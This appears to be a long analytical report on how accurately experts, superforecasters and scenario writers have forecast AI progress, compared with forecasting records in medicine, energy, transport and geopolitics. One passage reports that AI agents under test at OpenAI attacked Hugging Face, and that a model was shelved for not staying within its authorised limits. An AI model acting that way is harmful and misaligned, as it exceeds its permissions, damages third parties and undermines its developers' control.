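Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but this may be because they expected faster progress, not because they knew the field better. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate than the superforecasters. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32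 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the AI results may not be a good reason for planners to trust experts more.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. A no-change rule misses any jump in AI test scores, so its success across the whole set of questions is no reason to use it for AI. There is a better case for extending the trend, which also did well in the older studies of technology and energy costs. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule,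 but it did not beat the trend rule.

### Test scores since 2025

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose expert panel reports every five years, concluded in 2026 that few people had predicted where AI would be by then (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The accuracy of recent numerical forecasts depended on who made them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Late in 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon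 after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but between them they had solved three different problems. The score therefore rose by more than the range of problems that AI could solve, but the forecast was still too low.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls to a set level. At the 80% level, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later. Within three weeks, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours,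 close to the year-end forecast (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

A group recruited by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did much better. The 421 participants, who came mostly through social media and the site's newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

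| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
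| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey respondents were close on most of the tests, too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable given that OpenAI's o3 raised the score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Months later, most of the expert panel were still too cautious about the same test. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls predicting in August 2025 that the score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

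Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who adds the same two points to 10% and expects 12% will be far too low. The first reason limits the advice to follow the trend, because forecasters have to choose which years to measure it over, and in 2025 the two obvious choices led to very different predictions.

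### A mathematics problem, decades early

The largest known miss concerns mathematics. AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 addresses who had published at leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward for each, was about 2054.

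In the month the survey appeared, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, and the proof describes a case in which they do. Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that the work took 88 hours and that human researchers carried key ideas between teams of AI agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result is controversial, and Todd expects that formal validation could take several years. A strict grader might therefore wait before counting the milestone as reached, or refuse to credit the AI alone. Even allowing for these objections, the forecast of 2054 would be far off if the proof holds.

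But a median of 2054 is compatible with a sizeable chance of arrival by 2026. The 2016 survey included a related task that was in one way harder, because AI had to think up theorems worthy of top journals as well as prove them. The median forecast was 50 years, but the same researchers gave a 10% chance that it would happen within ten years, by 2026. For someone who needed ten years to prepare, that was a 10% chance of it arriving too early. Todd had himself given a 7% chance of a result like OpenAI's by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

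Some forecasters had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, reports a 2025 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the AI proof of a Millennium problem stands, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of 0.04 on this question and a forecast of 30% will have 0.49 (lower is better).

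The researchers' dates for the most general milestone have moved as well. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents saw an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, by Portfolio's account, though they give much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. None of these forecasts can be scored yet. But forecasters who have already taken all the available evidence into account should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, so three moves in the same direction suggest that the earlier groups had missed or underweighted some of it. Each survey reached a different set of people, which may explain part of the change.

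### Revenue

Forecasters have been further off on revenue than on most test scores, and their revenue forecasts have nearly always been too low. The AI Digest's 421 participants, who were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities, still predicted only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. Epoch AI concluded that neither a misreading of the question nor an out-of-date starting figure could explain the whole gap. Many participants had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

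Revenue again grew faster than forecast in 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast, $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026, is the only one of his that he thinks might prove too high. These errors matter to planners because revenue from one year pays for the next year's chips and staff. But fast revenue growth does not show that AI can do a whole job, because customers may pay for a tool that helps with small parts of a job or that they expect to become useful.

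### The pace of *AI 2027*

Most of these forecasts cover one quantity at a time. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted many at once and described AI systems automating their own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this preliminary figure to about 75%. At 65%, an advance predicted to take a year would take about 18 months.

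Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its market valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind schedule, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of its starting level. METR's time horizon was on pace with the forecasting model behind the scenario, but well behind the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

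The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75% for 2025, while averaging over categories gives about 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure, which is less favorable to their own scenario, and this is some reassurance that they graded themselves fairly. Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90% and ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario was too fast on most measures, so this ranking makes sense only because so many other forecasts were too slow by a wider margin. *AI 2027* also described the course its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they expected events to run somewhat behind it.

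### Work inside AI companies

Anyone who scores these forecasts with METR's time horizon is relying on software tasks that a computer can mark. Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that forecasts built on such tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He cited figures that OpenAI and Google had begun to publish on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks their own staff give them. Google's systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. OpenAI's reached the same rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted the length upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

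Estimates based on test scores put the horizon at roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long. METR had expected a gap because it times people who are generally skilled, and a specialist who knows a piece of software can sometimes finish the same task ten times faster. If that explained a tenfold difference, the test-based estimates would still be three or four times too long. The rest presumably comes from what tests leave out. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code.

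Planners can treat a gap of constant size as a fixed delay. If task lengths doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 20 months, and a 100-fold gap would mean a little over two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He reports that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If this continued, milestones that depend on real work would arrive years later than the tests suggested, and planners could not correct for it by adding a fixed delay.

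Four months of data from one company can't establish that. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as the systems improve, which would hold down the success rate. METR's tests avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but fixed tasks mislead in other ways, so the size of the gap is much more certain than its growth. The gap alone shows that people can forecast a test score accurately and still forecast useful work poorly.

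### Employment, output and company leaders

AI had not had large effects on the economy by late 2026. This is evidence only against forecasters who predicted such effects by then, though people often cite it against those who forecast fast progress. Todd writes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large change in employment or GDP so soon. They were right about the economy, but their forecasts of AI test scores for the same period were too low.

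Even where jobs have become scarcer, the cause is disputed. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in April 2026 many American economists blamed high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates, and thought companies that blamed AI for layoffs were hiding mismanagement. Some economists were beginning to take seriously the possibility that AI could soon disrupt employment. The use of AI at work has grown slightly faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. At that level, even large time savings on each assisted task would be hard to see in national statistics.

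Among forecasters, the heads of AI companies have most often been too early. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that when they said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18. He considers this a good record, and the error is small in months, but the wait could be up to three times as long as forecast. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, "two years" from a company leader would mean two to six. A preparation that takes five years would be three years late if the milestone arrived in two years, but could be ready in time if it arrived in six. Company leaders also have investors and customers to impress, so a planner has reason to discount their dates even where their record is fair.

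### Dates decades away

Experts have underestimated AI test scores, but their forecasting record doesn't justify either moving their dates for AI milestones decades away earlier or trusting those dates as they stand.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views deserved more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the size of the long-term risks they foresaw were close to zero. Similarly, among the AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

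People can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, whose predicted dates are decades later. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think progress on tests indicates progress towards replacing human workers. Even if both predicted the next round of scores perfectly, the results might not show either of them that he was wrong.

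Small errors about the pace of progress also cause larger errors in longer forecasts. If progress runs at 65% of the expected speed, a milestone expected in two years takes about three, and one expected in 20 years takes nearly 31. The speed is also unlikely to stay constant over 20 years. Short-range forecasters have done well by choosing the right recent trend and extending it. Forecasting a date in the 2040s requires predicting whether the trend will change, for instance because money or computing power runs short, or because AI speeds up its own development. Forecasters get little practice at predicting such changes from a few years in which the trend held.

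It is also unclear which way a correction should go. Researchers used to give machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task by 2061, and they have since moved that date to 2042. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Someone who now takes several more years off every date because experts' past forecasts were too late may be correcting for an error that the experts have already fixed.

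More forecasts can be checked soon. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The researchers gave several milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will give almost no reason to prefer either group's view of 2050, since the experts gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

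## Which fields' track records carry over poorly to AI timelines?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI milestones that are decades away, so planners may look to fields where long-range forecasts can already be checked. Doctors who run clinical trials nearly always finish later than they expect, but that error justifies moving every AI developer's date later only if AI forecasts go wrong for the same reasons. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, warns that the quality of experts' intuition varies drastically with the field and the kind of judgment, so researchers have to test it field by field.

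### What to compare

Whether a record carries over to AI depends mainly on six features of the field it comes from.

In the older studies, forecasts that extended a steady, measured trend did best. AI has such trends in computing power, investment and test scores, but extending them doesn't directly give a date for AI that can do every job. RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, therefore rates computing power and investment as robust signals of AI's direction, and predictions of a particular year as weak ones.

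A sharply defined milestone, such as a country testing a nuclear weapon, is easier to date. But the RAND review points out that an AI system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to general AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involve.

Construction, permits and trials take a minimum amount of time. A drug trial that follows each patient for two years can't finish in one. Such projects can be many years late but only slightly early, so forecasters who overlook possible delays tend to be too optimistic. Training an AI model has fewer of these limits, although building the data centre has many.

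In fields with many similar past cases, forecasters can count how often projects succeed and how long they take, but general AI has no past cases. RAND compares AI forecasting to the early stages of climate projection and pandemic modelling, where the events that matter are too rare to give regular feedback.

In some fields, early success speeds up later progress, so a forecaster who is slightly too cautious about the early steps will be badly wrong about the later ones. Forecasts can also affect whether or when the predicted event happens, by attracting money or by alarming people enough to prevent it.

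| Field | Like AI | Unlike AI | How a borrowed correction would err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communication | steady measured trends | milestones that follow closely from the trend | little error for test scores, too much confidence for general AI |
| Energy costs | experts underestimated progress | a known product with one measured quantity | too early where lower cost is not enough |
| Transport infrastructure | data centres and adoption need building work and permits | copying finished software takes little time | too late for abilities, perhaps about right for adoption |
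| Medicine | developers forecast their own projects | long trials, many past cases | too late if it comes from ordinary trials, perhaps too early if it comes from pandemic vaccines |
| Geopolitics | a few rivals, some of them secretive | slow change, known base rates | too late |
| Single breakthroughs | may depend on an idea nobody has had | no trend before the breakthrough | in either direction |

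### Computing and energy costs

Computing is the closest match, because its forecasters, like the people who have recently forecast AI test scores well, had steady trends to extend.

But some of computing's good record comes from a forecast that companies worked to fulfil. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. According to the RAND review, the American semiconductor industry then used "Moore's Law" as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments plan years ahead. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Forecasts of chip performance were therefore accurate partly because the industry kept to its plan. AI companies also race to keep up with each other, but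 they have no shared roadmap to general AI, and nobody knows whether more computing power will be enough to reach it. A planner who relied on computing's record would be too confident in any date experts gave for general AI.

Energy experts' record of forecasting costs carries over poorly to many AI milestones. They expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, which may be a good reason to expect the price of using an AI model with a given level of ability to fall faster than forecast. But forecasters of solar power already knew that solar panels worked and only had to predict what they would cost. Many AI milestones require a system to do something no system has done before, which a falling price does not guarantee.

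### Transport infrastructure

A railway needs land, permits and years of building, and a delay at one stage usually holds up the next. The data centres and power supplies behind AI face similar limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic lists energy and chip shortages among the possible causes of a stall in AI progress. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because it hasn't seen progress flatten so far.

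Once a company has trained a model, it can offer the model worldwide without building anything in users' towns. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A planner who expected AI's abilities to arrive as slowly as railways would prepare too late.

One lesson does carry over to AI from the Japanese experts who found it hard to choose between battery and hydrogen cars. Anyone who forecasts that AI will reach a milestone with a particular design, such as today's language models, also risks picking the wrong design. Forecasters can avoid this risk by specifying only what the machine must do.

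### Clinical trials

People who run clinical trials, like AI developers, often forecast their own projects. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials to estimate the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by its registered date. The 740 who replied were too optimistic about all three.

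| Outcome | Trials scored | Average forecast | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closed on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators' forecasts of timing scored about twice as badly as forecasting 50% for every trial. In the trial registry, 27.3% of comparable trials had finished on time, and forecasting 27.3% for every trial would have scored 0.14.

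The investigators were also poor at predicting which trials would be late. When one trial closed on time and another did not, they had given the punctual one a higher probability of closing on time in only about 55% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were better at predicting whether the treatment would work, with an equivalent figure of about 76%. AI developers may likewise know more about what will work than about when it will be ready.

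Only one in six investigators replied, and the rest may have been better or worse forecasters. A trial that closed even one day late counted as a failure, so the 13.4% shows how rarely trials close on time, but not how many months a planner should add.

Clinical trials often run late because researchers can't find enough patients, which is not a problem for a company training a language model. Applying the track record of clinical trials to forecasts of AI test scores would probably make the predicted dates too late. That record is more relevant to AI products that need clinical trials, such as software that recommends treatments.

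### A vaccine ahead of schedule

Medical experts can also be too cautious. Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in June 2020 for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020). On average, the specialists' best guess was that a vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada in September or October 2021, and their soonest date was June 2021 (Carnegie Mellon University, *McGill-CMU Study*, 2020). The United States opened vaccination to everyone aged 16 or over on 19 April 2021.

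Their forecast for people at the highest risk was also too late, with February 2021 as the soonest date. According to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey about faster vaccine development, the first vaccines were approved within 326 days of the virus's genome being sequenced, which means before the end of 2020.

These errors are only one piece of evidence, because the same few vaccines determined both answers. The specialists also attached no probability to "soonest", so nobody can check their calibration.

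Kane and colleagues turned to experts because the research effort was unprecedented, and they warned that past vaccine timelines might be a poor guide to a pandemic vaccine. The experts did not allow enough for this difference. AI also attracts exceptional money and effort, so in that respect it resembles the pandemic vaccines more than an ordinary trial. But vaccine developers knew what kind of product they were trying to make, and general AI may need methods nobody has thought of. A planner who moved AI dates earlier because the vaccine came early could therefore expect AI too soon.

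### Borders and nuclear weapons

The 25-year forecasts in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts have come due, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasts are a rare long-range record that includes probabilities.

Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Over 25 years, the answer was "yes" to 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

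The table gives the Brier scores, with specialists in each subject counted as experts.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always the true base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
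| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts' excellent score of 0.05 at 25 years came partly from easy questions. Most countries on the list never declared a nuclear weapon, so someone who wrote "no change" every time would have scored 0.12. The experts still showed skill. On average they gave a 72% chance to the nuclear declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, and North Korea held its first in 2006.

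Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. They gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, compared with 41% from non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb relies on scientific principles that are much better defined than the causes of secession or border changes.

Only four of the study's 1988 forecasters and 11 of its 1997 group were nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The experts' success at spotting new nuclear powers depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

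The result also depends a lot on luck. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. If a nuclear war had broken out in that time, the experts would have scored worse on these questions, 0.85 against 0.73.

AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways. A few governments and companies are competing, partly in secret, and outsiders can look for large facilities such as data centres, as they once looked for reactors. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that change rarely, so their forecasters could start by assuming that most countries would stay as they were, then raise the probability for a few. Nobody knows the base rate for a milestone such as general AI, and "no change" would have been a very bad forecast for recent AI test scores. A planner who started from "no change"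 in AI would expect milestones too late. It would also be overconfident to conclude that experts can generally see 25 years ahead, since they could not do so even on the border questions.

### Single breakthroughs

The stories about flight and the nuclear chain reaction would be the best guide if general AI depended on one missing idea. The RAND review describes researchers who believe that it does, and that today's AI systems may be unable to find it themselves. Forecasters would then have no trend from which to project the date of the discovery. The review also cites Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from non-experts' dates and from predictions that had already failed, as one would expect if expertise did little to improve forecasts.

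Other researchers doubt that an idea is missing, because AI models have so far improved fairly predictably as companies used more computing power and data. Historical examples can't settle this, since Fermi's reactor came early and commercial fusion power is late. They are a reason to spread the probability over a wider range of dates, but not to move the middle of the range earlier or later.

### AI that does AI research

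The most distinctive feature of AI is that it can help produce better AI. Some version of this happens in many fields. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and cheaper solar panels sell in larger numbers, which makes them cheaper still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) calls these feedback loops and distinguishes them from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without more human researchers, computing power for training or other outside inputs.

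A feedback loop in which AI improves AI may not be enough to make progress accelerate. Suppose that AI does all of the research, and that making a system 10% better lets it do 10% more research a month. If the next improvement of the same size needs 15% more research than the last, it will take longer to arrive, and progress will slow. If it needs only 5% more, it will arrive sooner, and progress will accelerate as long as the pattern continues. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, contrary to what some writers assume.

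Anthropic's 2026 figures show how strong the feedback loop has become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's main constraint is now the time people have to review code, while The Decoder puts Claude's share of the code at over 90%. In a September post, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by the company's own models. However, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

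Both findings can be true because of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process only helps until another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project will take 55% as long as before, so it will run about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

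The RAND review also cautions that as improvements become harder to find, companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is happening, because AI companies hold the most useful data, and their staff have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes.

None of the six fields has a record of technology taking over most of its own research. If AI's progress becomes self-sustaining, dates based on these fields' records will probably be too late, possibly by a long way. The records will be more useful if people remain the bottleneck. A planner therefore has reason to give early dates more probability than the records alone suggest, but they don't show how much more.

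### Warnings that change the date

Optimistic forecasts can speed up AI development by attracting money and talent, while signs of danger can slow it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Someone who had predicted an October release because the model would be capable enough by then could have been right about the technology but wrong about the date.

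A long international pause in AI development would matter to a forecast for the 2040s, though a two-week pause hardly would. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. If alarming forecasts led governments to use such a mechanism, AI would arrive later and the forecasts would look too early.

Something similar may have affected the nuclear forecasts. Over 25 years, experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about four percentage points, and non-experts by about six. Both groups may have been too pessimistic, or governments may have acted on similar fears and stopped some countries from building a bomb. A planner who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that the warnings had been unnecessary.

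### Test scores and everyday use

Which field's track record is most useful depends on which AI milestone the planner cares about. Suppose a hospital wants to know when AI will read most of its scans. An AI system must first reach a certain accuracy on a test, and trends in computing and earlier scores are the best guide to when that will happen. Regulators may then require trials, which are likely to run late. The hospital must also buy equipment, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and these steps may be as slow as building infrastructure. Applying the same correction to the whole forecast would be wrong for at least one of these stages.

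Researchers disagree about how long the last stage takes. The RAND review points out that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. It also describes a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the speed of today's programmers, but it is still a reason to distrust users' own reports of how much AI helps them. Some researchers, however, expect very capable AI to overcome obstacles to its own adoption by adapting to each workplace and learning on the job. Electricity could do neither, so forecasts based on its record may overestimate how long the adoption of such systems will take.

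RAND also doubts that a good record on short, precise questions shows skill at forecasting general AI. For example, a forecaster may judge well whether AI will pass 90% on the MMLU exam by a certain year, but not when AI will match human intelligence in general. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no relationship to their views of long-term risk, which is consistent with RAND's doubt.

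Tetlock and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern. The nuclear experts were already slightly ahead after five years and still ahead after 25, but only the deadline changed between those forecasts. In RAND's example, the forecaster has to predict further into the future and also answer a different, much vaguer question. A planner therefore has some reason to trust a forecaster with a good short-range record when the later milestone uses the same measure, such as a higher score on the same kind of test. That record is much weaker support for the same person's date for AI that can do every job.

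## What can be learned from experts who disagree about timing?

Planners cannot use another field's forecasting record to correct the dates that AI experts give, so they have to work with the dates themselves, which are decades apart. Some of the gap exists because the forecasters were predicting different milestones. The reasons for the remaining disagreement affect how a planner should combine the forecasts.

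### Two sets of dates from 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a middle date of 2047.

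The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives much earlier dates for what it calls an automated coder. This is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In a later update, their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

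These are dates for very different milestones.

| | Expert panel's AGI | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | programs well enough that a leading AI company would sooner lose its engineers |
| Availability | on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | in use inside one company |
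| What fixes the date | most panel members agree that it exists | it exists |
| Assumption behind the date | it happens before 2100 | AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible |

The higher standard, the requirement that the system be on sale and the wait for a majority to agree all make the panel's date later. The panel's assumption makes its date look earlier than it is, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that included, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the date with an even chance falls in the late 2050s. (These figures are approximate, since they combine medians from separate answers.)

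The AI Futures forecasters did not settle whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns, such as government intervention, until the later update. Their earlier published material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be no slowdowns. If governments do slow AI down, the automated coder could arrive years after these dates without the forecasts being wrong.

Some disagreement remains even when everyone forecasts the same thing. The panel also predicted when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time, on METR's measure, at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the length of tasks AI systems could complete at that success rate was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April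 2026 to eight hours early in 2027, about three years before the experts' date.

### Different words, different dates

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's 2026 review, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. By comparison, the middle half of the expert panel's AGI forecast covers 26 years.

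An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do nearly any job. Part of the 69-year gap between the two dates may be a real delay, if researchers who read about the automation of labour pictured companies replacing their staff. But adoption is unlikely to take that long when the machines are better at everything. More probably, many researchers had not thought about how the two milestones relate. Their date for the automation of labour was also less stable. It moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, nearly four times as far as the date for tasks.

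Even when the definition stays the same, changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The RAND review, most of which language models wrote and people then checked, defines "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently. In one place it means outperforming people at every task, and in another it means doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier. A planner can avoid much of this confusion by writing down the milestone that matters for the decision and asking every expert about it in more than one wording.

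### Evidence, models and incentives

Experts who define a milestone the same way may still disagree about its timing because they have seen different evidence, or because they share the evidence but disagree about how progress works. The AI Futures forecasters published a model simple enough to separate these two causes by hand.

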